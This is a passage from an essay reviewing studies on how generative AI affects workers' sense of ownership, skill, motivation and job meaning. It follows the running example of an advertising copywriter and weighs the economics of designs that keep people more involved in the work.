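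This result is encouraging, but the confirming-only rules were stricter than those of most real jobs. Students could not even put their own ideas into a prompt. An employee who tells the software what she wants and accepts what it writes has more influence, so asking her for a full outline might help less. The students also estimated their own times and had little reason to hurry, because they earned course credit in a fixed session. Someone with a quota of advertisements might save far more time by confirming. The comparisons with writing alone are weaker still, because everyone wrote alone first and had practised by the second day.

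Satisfaction rose among the students who supplied the idea and outline, even though they wrote none of the sentences, so deciding what happens in a short story may matter more to people than choosing the words. The timing of AI's help may also matter. Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues (2025) warn that AI can stifle creativity if people use it too early, because they fix on the ideas it offers. Their paper, *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI*, summarizes a workshop of 56 researchers and designers. If the copywriter sees thirty drafts about "peace of mind" before she has thought about savings accounts, she may find it hard to think of anything else.

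### Who writes the draft

*Between the Spark and the System* (Zwingmann, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at LMU Munich in which 400 people in the UK were asked to play a journalist and write a short article with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. In the "augmentation" condition, people wrote the whole article themselves and could then have the AI revise it. In the "automation" condition, they entered a title, some keywords and a length, and the AI wrote a draft that they could edit. The automation condition is close to the copywriter's actual job of correcting AI drafts.

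On seven-point scales, people who wrote first rated their ownership of the article at 5.45, compared with 3.97 for those who started from an AI draft. That gap is about one standard deviation, which is very large for such a small change in procedure. Their creative role identity, meaning how far they felt and thought like a journalist, was also higher, at 5.14 against 4.37, or about half a standard deviation. The ownership result agrees with the finding by Lee and colleagues that people who drafted before using AI kept most of their sense of ownership. The people who received AI drafts here were free to edit them, which Lee and colleagues did not test, but they still scored lower on both measures.

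Zwingmann and colleagues also varied how much the task mattered by having half of the participants write about a shortage of teachers and half about pineapple on pizza. They expected people to mind an AI draft more when the subject was important, but found no such difference. People may like to write their own articles even about pizza toppings, but the two subjects also didn't feel very different to participants, who rated the meaningfulness of the task at 5.11 for teachers and 4.61 for pizza. By the researchers' estimates, the effect on identity through ownership could be anywhere from about 45% smaller to 29% larger for the important subject. Employers therefore can't tell from this experiment whether it is safe to automate trivial writing.

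In the statistical analysis, the difference in ownership accounted for the whole difference in identity. I would not put much weight on this, because participants answered both sets of questions at the same time, and both asked how proud they felt. The participants were also not journalists, and most finished the study in about 11 minutes. Someone with twenty years in a newsroom may keep her sense of identity after working with a few AI drafts, or may resent them more.

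Zwingmann and colleagues do not compare how long people took or how good their articles were, so their experiment does not show how much time or quality is lost when people write the first draft themselves. AI saved the most time on drafting in Hosanagar and Ahn's experiment, which suggests that the loss of time could be large. If the copywriter spends two hours drafting an advertisement and ten minutes having it polished, the agency gets few of the savings it bought the software for. Writing a one-page outline instead would take her much less time. It would probably also protect less of her ownership, although no experiment described here separately varies who has the idea and who writes the draft.

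### Who decides, and who speaks first

Many plans for AI at work give people a supervisory role, in which the system acts and the person watches for mistakes. Sadeghian and colleagues (2024) compared this with advisory and interactive arrangements in an online experiment where people judged jobs from descriptions. In the advisory arrangement, the AI usually recommends and the person decides. In the interactive one, they work through the task together. People expected to find the job more satisfying when they dealt directly with the AI, took part in decisions and remained accountable for the outcome. They judged work most meaningful when the AI was a teammate in the interactive arrangement.

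Self-determination theory would predict this result, which also fits the complaints of programmers who now supervise agents. But the interactive job differed from the supervisory one in several ways, including how much the person did and what role the AI had, so the experiment can't show which difference people liked. Participants also only imagined working with an AI teammate, and lively exchanges with one may be harder to sustain many times a day.

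There is also a practical case for keeping decisions with people. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, reviewed research on automation and concluded that automation brings more benefits and fewer problems when machines gather information, analyse it or carry out an action than when they make the decision. A person who has taken no part in a decision often doesn't know enough to take over when the system fails. Irons and colleagues also note that working back and forth with AI adds steps that neither full automation nor a simple recommendation requires, and that an organisation with far more cases than its staff can look at has to process some without a person.

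Another choice is whether AI should speak only when asked. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *The New Social Image*, showed 50 people four videos of a team meeting in which an AI called TAI helped the team leader through a speaker on the table. TAI gave either good or poor suggestions, and either volunteered them or waited for the leader to ask. In the video where it volunteered good suggestions, for example, the leader asked the team for their holiday plans, and TAI broke in to propose that everyone mark them on a shared calendar. Half the participants answered as the leader and half as a member of the team.

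The table shows some of the ratings. Motivating potential is Hackman and Oldham's score, which here runs from 1 to 125. The other two ratings run from 1 to 7.

| How TAI behaved | Motivating potential, as leader | Motivating potential, as team member | Leader's accountability, as leader | TAI seen as a superior, as leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor suggestions, when asked | 46 | 48 | 5.4 | 1.6 |
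| Poor suggestions, unasked | 44 | 41 | 5.5 | 2.1 |
| Good suggestions, when asked | 50 | 41 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| Good suggestions, unasked | 22 | 18 | 4.5 | 5.2 |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that people generally felt better about the leader's job when the AI was less competent or less proactive, but almost all of the harm came from a capable AI that spoke unasked. People who imagined being the leader rated the job's motivating potential highest, and felt most confident in their own ability, when the study's AI, TAI, was capable but waited. Accountability, which Ghosh and colleagues treat as part of ownership, was lowest when TAI was both capable and proactive, and one participant described the leader in that video as "TAI's assistant".

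Team members were less impressed than leaders when TAI gave good suggestions on request. Some thought the leader had to consult TAI because he had few ideas of his own. A manager may therefore feel helped by AI while her staff think less of her, and using it in private might prevent this.

With only 25 people in each group, the exact scores are uncertain, and nobody worked with TAI. Participants called the proactive TAI bossy and complained that it constantly interrupted them in front of the team, so they may have objected to its rudeness as much as to its initiative. A suggestion in the margin of a document might bother people much less. Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment by Peng and others with service robots that supports a middle course. People found it inappropriate for a robot to act on strong assumptions about their needs, and preferred one that guessed what they wanted and let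 them confirm it. This fits the finding by Ranjit and colleagues that workers want AI that adapts to them and lets them challenge it.

But restraint can slow people down. Ghosh and colleagues describe a study by Xu and others in which people removed identifying details from video. They worked faster and missed less with a "zealous" AI that flagged many possible details than with a "restrained" one that flagged only those it identified with high confidence. A copywriter who must ask for help also won't ask about an error she hasn't noticed. A sensible compromise would be an AI that interrupts her about a wrong interest rate, which could get the bank fined, but comments on her jokes only when she asks.

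### Which tasks to keep

Surveys in earlier sections found that people mostly want to hand over dull and pointless tasks to AI. Irons and colleagues likewise include meaning and enjoyment among their criteria for choosing how to use AI, alongside accuracy, workload and the need to keep skills. An employer who followed this advice would have to find out which tasks each person enjoys. Tankelevitch and colleagues compare some workers to sculptors, who like to shape the material directly, and others to miners, who like to sift through it for something valuable and could be happy going through thirty AI drafts.

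Automating every easy task can also make work less satisfying. Ghosh and colleagues describe research by Waardenburg (2024) at an organisation that automated simple customer-service requests. Emotional support became a larger part of employees' work, and they found more meaning in it. But they missed the "take-a-breather" tasks and were less satisfied because the remaining work was psychologically heavy. The telemarketers in an earlier section had a similar experience. An employer could leave some easy requests with staff, though the software would then save less time.

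When a person wants to keep a task but needs help with it, AI can assist with the process instead of supplying the answer. For example, it might ask a copywriter who would open the savings account she is advertising, or point out that her second paragraph contradicts her first, and leave the writing to her. This should protect her competence, because she still solves the problem. According to Tankelevitch and colleagues, research suggests that this kind of partial help is most suitable when a task is unfamiliar, involves complex decisions or creativity, or is something the person wants to learn.

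Most of the evidence for this kind of help concerns skill, not enjoyment. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews experiments that gave some people access to AI and then tested what they had learned. In one, by Shen and Tamkin, software engineers who used AI while learning a new programming library scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards than those who didn't, and did not finish significantly faster. Engineers who engaged with the AI's help seemed to learn more than those who delegated the work to it, though the engineers chose how to use it. In another, by Barcaui, people who studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than people who studied in the traditional way.

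People can lose skill without losing interest. In an experiment by Fan and colleagues with 117 people, described in the same review, those who had ChatGPT's support wrote better essays but did not detectably differ from the others in knowledge gained or intrinsic motivation. So an AI that gives hints instead of answers may keep the copywriter competent without making her any happier in the short run. Some people will also insist on the answer. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback encouraging people to reflect on their own thinking led them to hand less over to an AI assistant, which is useful when they want to learn but could irritate them when they just want to finish the work.

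### Alternating between AI and solo work

Another common suggestion is to alternate between working with AI and working alone, so that people gain speed from AI but still get the satisfaction of solo work. The experiments described so far offer little direct support for this, because they switched people only once and didn't compare a mixed schedule with a day of nothing but AI. Wu and colleagues found that motivation fell when people went from ChatGPT to solo work, which is a reason to worry about frequent switching.

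Whether alternating would help depends on what causes the loss. Suppose the copywriter works four hours a day with AI and four alone, and finds the first half-hour of solo work dull whenever it follows work with AI. If she switches every hour, starting with AI, two of her four solo hours are dull. If she does all her AI work in the morning, only half an hour is dull. If she works alone in the morning and uses AI after lunch, she may have no dull time at all, unless the effect lasts overnight. But if AI harms her mainly through lack of practice, the order hardly matters, because she writes alone for four hours in every case.

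Alternating between AI-assisted and solo work could make things worse if the problem is the contrast between the two. If the problem is too little practice working alone, alternating would help no more than any other schedule with the same solo hours. It would help most if people tire of either kind of work after an hour or so. A proper test would vary the schedule over several weeks while keeping total time with AI the same, and measure both people's interest and their unaided work.

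The case for having people do more by themselves is stronger while they are learning. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) cites a 2024 study, *Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect*, whose full title links partly automated AI during training with better motivation, engagement and skill. The lost productivity falls mainly in the first months, when a new employee is slow anyway.

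### Who chooses

All of these designs could feel different if workers chose them. A copywriter who decides to write her own outlines has more autonomy than one whose manager orders her to, even if they do the same work. But a large survey experiment suggests that promising workers a say does little to make them optimistic about new technology.

*Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (Armstrong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 9,000 workers in nine countries. Participants read about a hypothetical technology called Alpha that their employer would give them. A random third learned nothing more, a third learned they could give input on how best to use it, and a third learned they would get a bonus if it made them more productive. All then rated how Alpha would affect their productivity, pay, control over their work, opportunities to develop and job security.

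The prospect of a bonus raised the average rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the prospect of giving input lowered it by 0.03, which could be chance. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that financial incentives improve workers' attitudes and that giving input has no significant effect. Amazon sponsored the survey, though the researchers say they designed it and did the research independently.

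The bonus effect is statistically reliable but tiny, at about 0.07 standard deviations. Part of it is almost guaranteed, because one of the five ratings averaged to measure it was about pay. A quarter-point rise in that rating alone would have produced the entire effect. But Armstrong and colleagues found that the bonus also made people more optimistic about job security, so the pay rating can't explain all of it. Perhaps people thought that a company with money for bonuses was unlikely to lay them off.

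The result for giving workers a say is even harder to interpret. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, participants only read that they could give input, and many may have expected their employer to ignore it. They were also invited to comment on how to use Alpha after the employer had decided to adopt it. The questions were about what Alpha would do to the job. A worker could enjoy having a say and find her work more meaningful as a result, without believing that it would raise her pay or make her job safer.

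Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that many workers may care more about other things. In the United States, 70% said that pay was important to enjoying their work, though a majority, 57%, said the same of control over what they do and when. Workers who felt valued by their employer were also more optimistic about automation, by roughly 0.1 points on a similar scale. This is compatible with the idea that a real say matters more than a sentence promising one, but people who like their employer may be optimistic about everything it does.

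People may not always need to choose which work to do themselves and which to give to AI. Ghosh and colleagues describe an experiment by Hemmer and others (2023) in which an AI system decided which work to delegate to people. Participants' self-efficacy and satisfaction rose whether or not they knew the AI was delegating, possibly because it gave them cases they could handle well. Letting staff choose also creates a problem for employers, since some will use AI for everything and others for nothing, and clients may notice the difference.

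### Why engaging designs may lose out

In the story-writing experiment, designs with more human input seemed to give better work in the same time. If that were always true, employers would adopt them without any concern for meaning. But passive use is usually the quickest way for an individual to finish, and better AI makes the extra human work less valuable.

Suppose the copywriter's time costs her agency $40 an hour. She can approve an AI draft in 15 minutes, which costs $10, or spend an hour developing her own idea with AI, which costs $40. If clients will pay $50 more for the second kind of advertisement, the agency gains $20 each time she does it. If the software improves until clients will pay only $10 more, the agency loses $20 each time, because her work now adds less to what the software could have done alone.

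Her enjoyment might make up some of that loss. A design that preserved half a standard deviation of work meaning would be worth $107 a month to her at De Schouwer and colleagues' price, enough to cover the agency's loss on about five advertisements. If she made forty a month, all in the engaging way, the agency would lose $800, so it might reserve that method for the few campaigns she cares about most.

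Even the $107 benefits the agency only if she would accept lower pay or stay longer in return. In a survey experiment on workplace safety systems, Nikolova found that AI can worsen important aspects of job quality other than pay, while what people considered a fair wage changed little. If workers don't ask for more money when their jobs get worse, managers won't see the cost of the cheaper design in wages.

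Lee and colleagues found that passive use is pleasant at first, so workers may not resist it themselves. Competition adds to the temptation. If the copywriter spends an hour on one advertisement while a colleague approves four AI drafts, she looks slow, and she may give up her outlines even though both of them would rather work her way. The agency could solve this by requiring an outline from everyone, but it would still have to compete with agencies that don't.

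How quickly this problem grows depends on whether human ideas keep improving the work. Hosanagar and Ahn expect the differences between their designs to persist as AI improves. ChatGPT 3.5 scored higher than the average student on a test of verbal creativity, 85.7 to 82.2, yet stories were still better when students supplied ideas. Students may have contributed something other than inventiveness, such as personal experience. But ChatGPT 3.5 is now very old, and a current model might write a more interesting story than most students could outline. People could still find it satisfying to supply ideas that no longer improve the work, but employers would have less and less reason to pay for those ideas.

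Some employers will still have commercial reasons to keep people involved. A bank that needs staff to spot bad lending decisions has to let them make some decisions themselves, or they will lose the ability. An advertising agency whose campaigns look like everyone else's will struggle to keep clients, and stories in Hosanagar and Ahn's experiment were more varied when people supplied the ideas. But employers can easily neglect these benefits, because skills fade slowly, trained staff may leave for a competitor, and a copywriter who sees only her own advertisement can't tell that it resembles many others.

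A freelance illustrator can choose how to divide the work more freely than an employee can, because she both loses the income from working slowly and gets the enjoyment. If she would rather draw for three hours than correct a generated picture for one, she can accept fewer commissions, provided she can live on the fees. An employee with the same preference has to persuade a manager, who would pay for the extra two hours without sharing the enjoyment.
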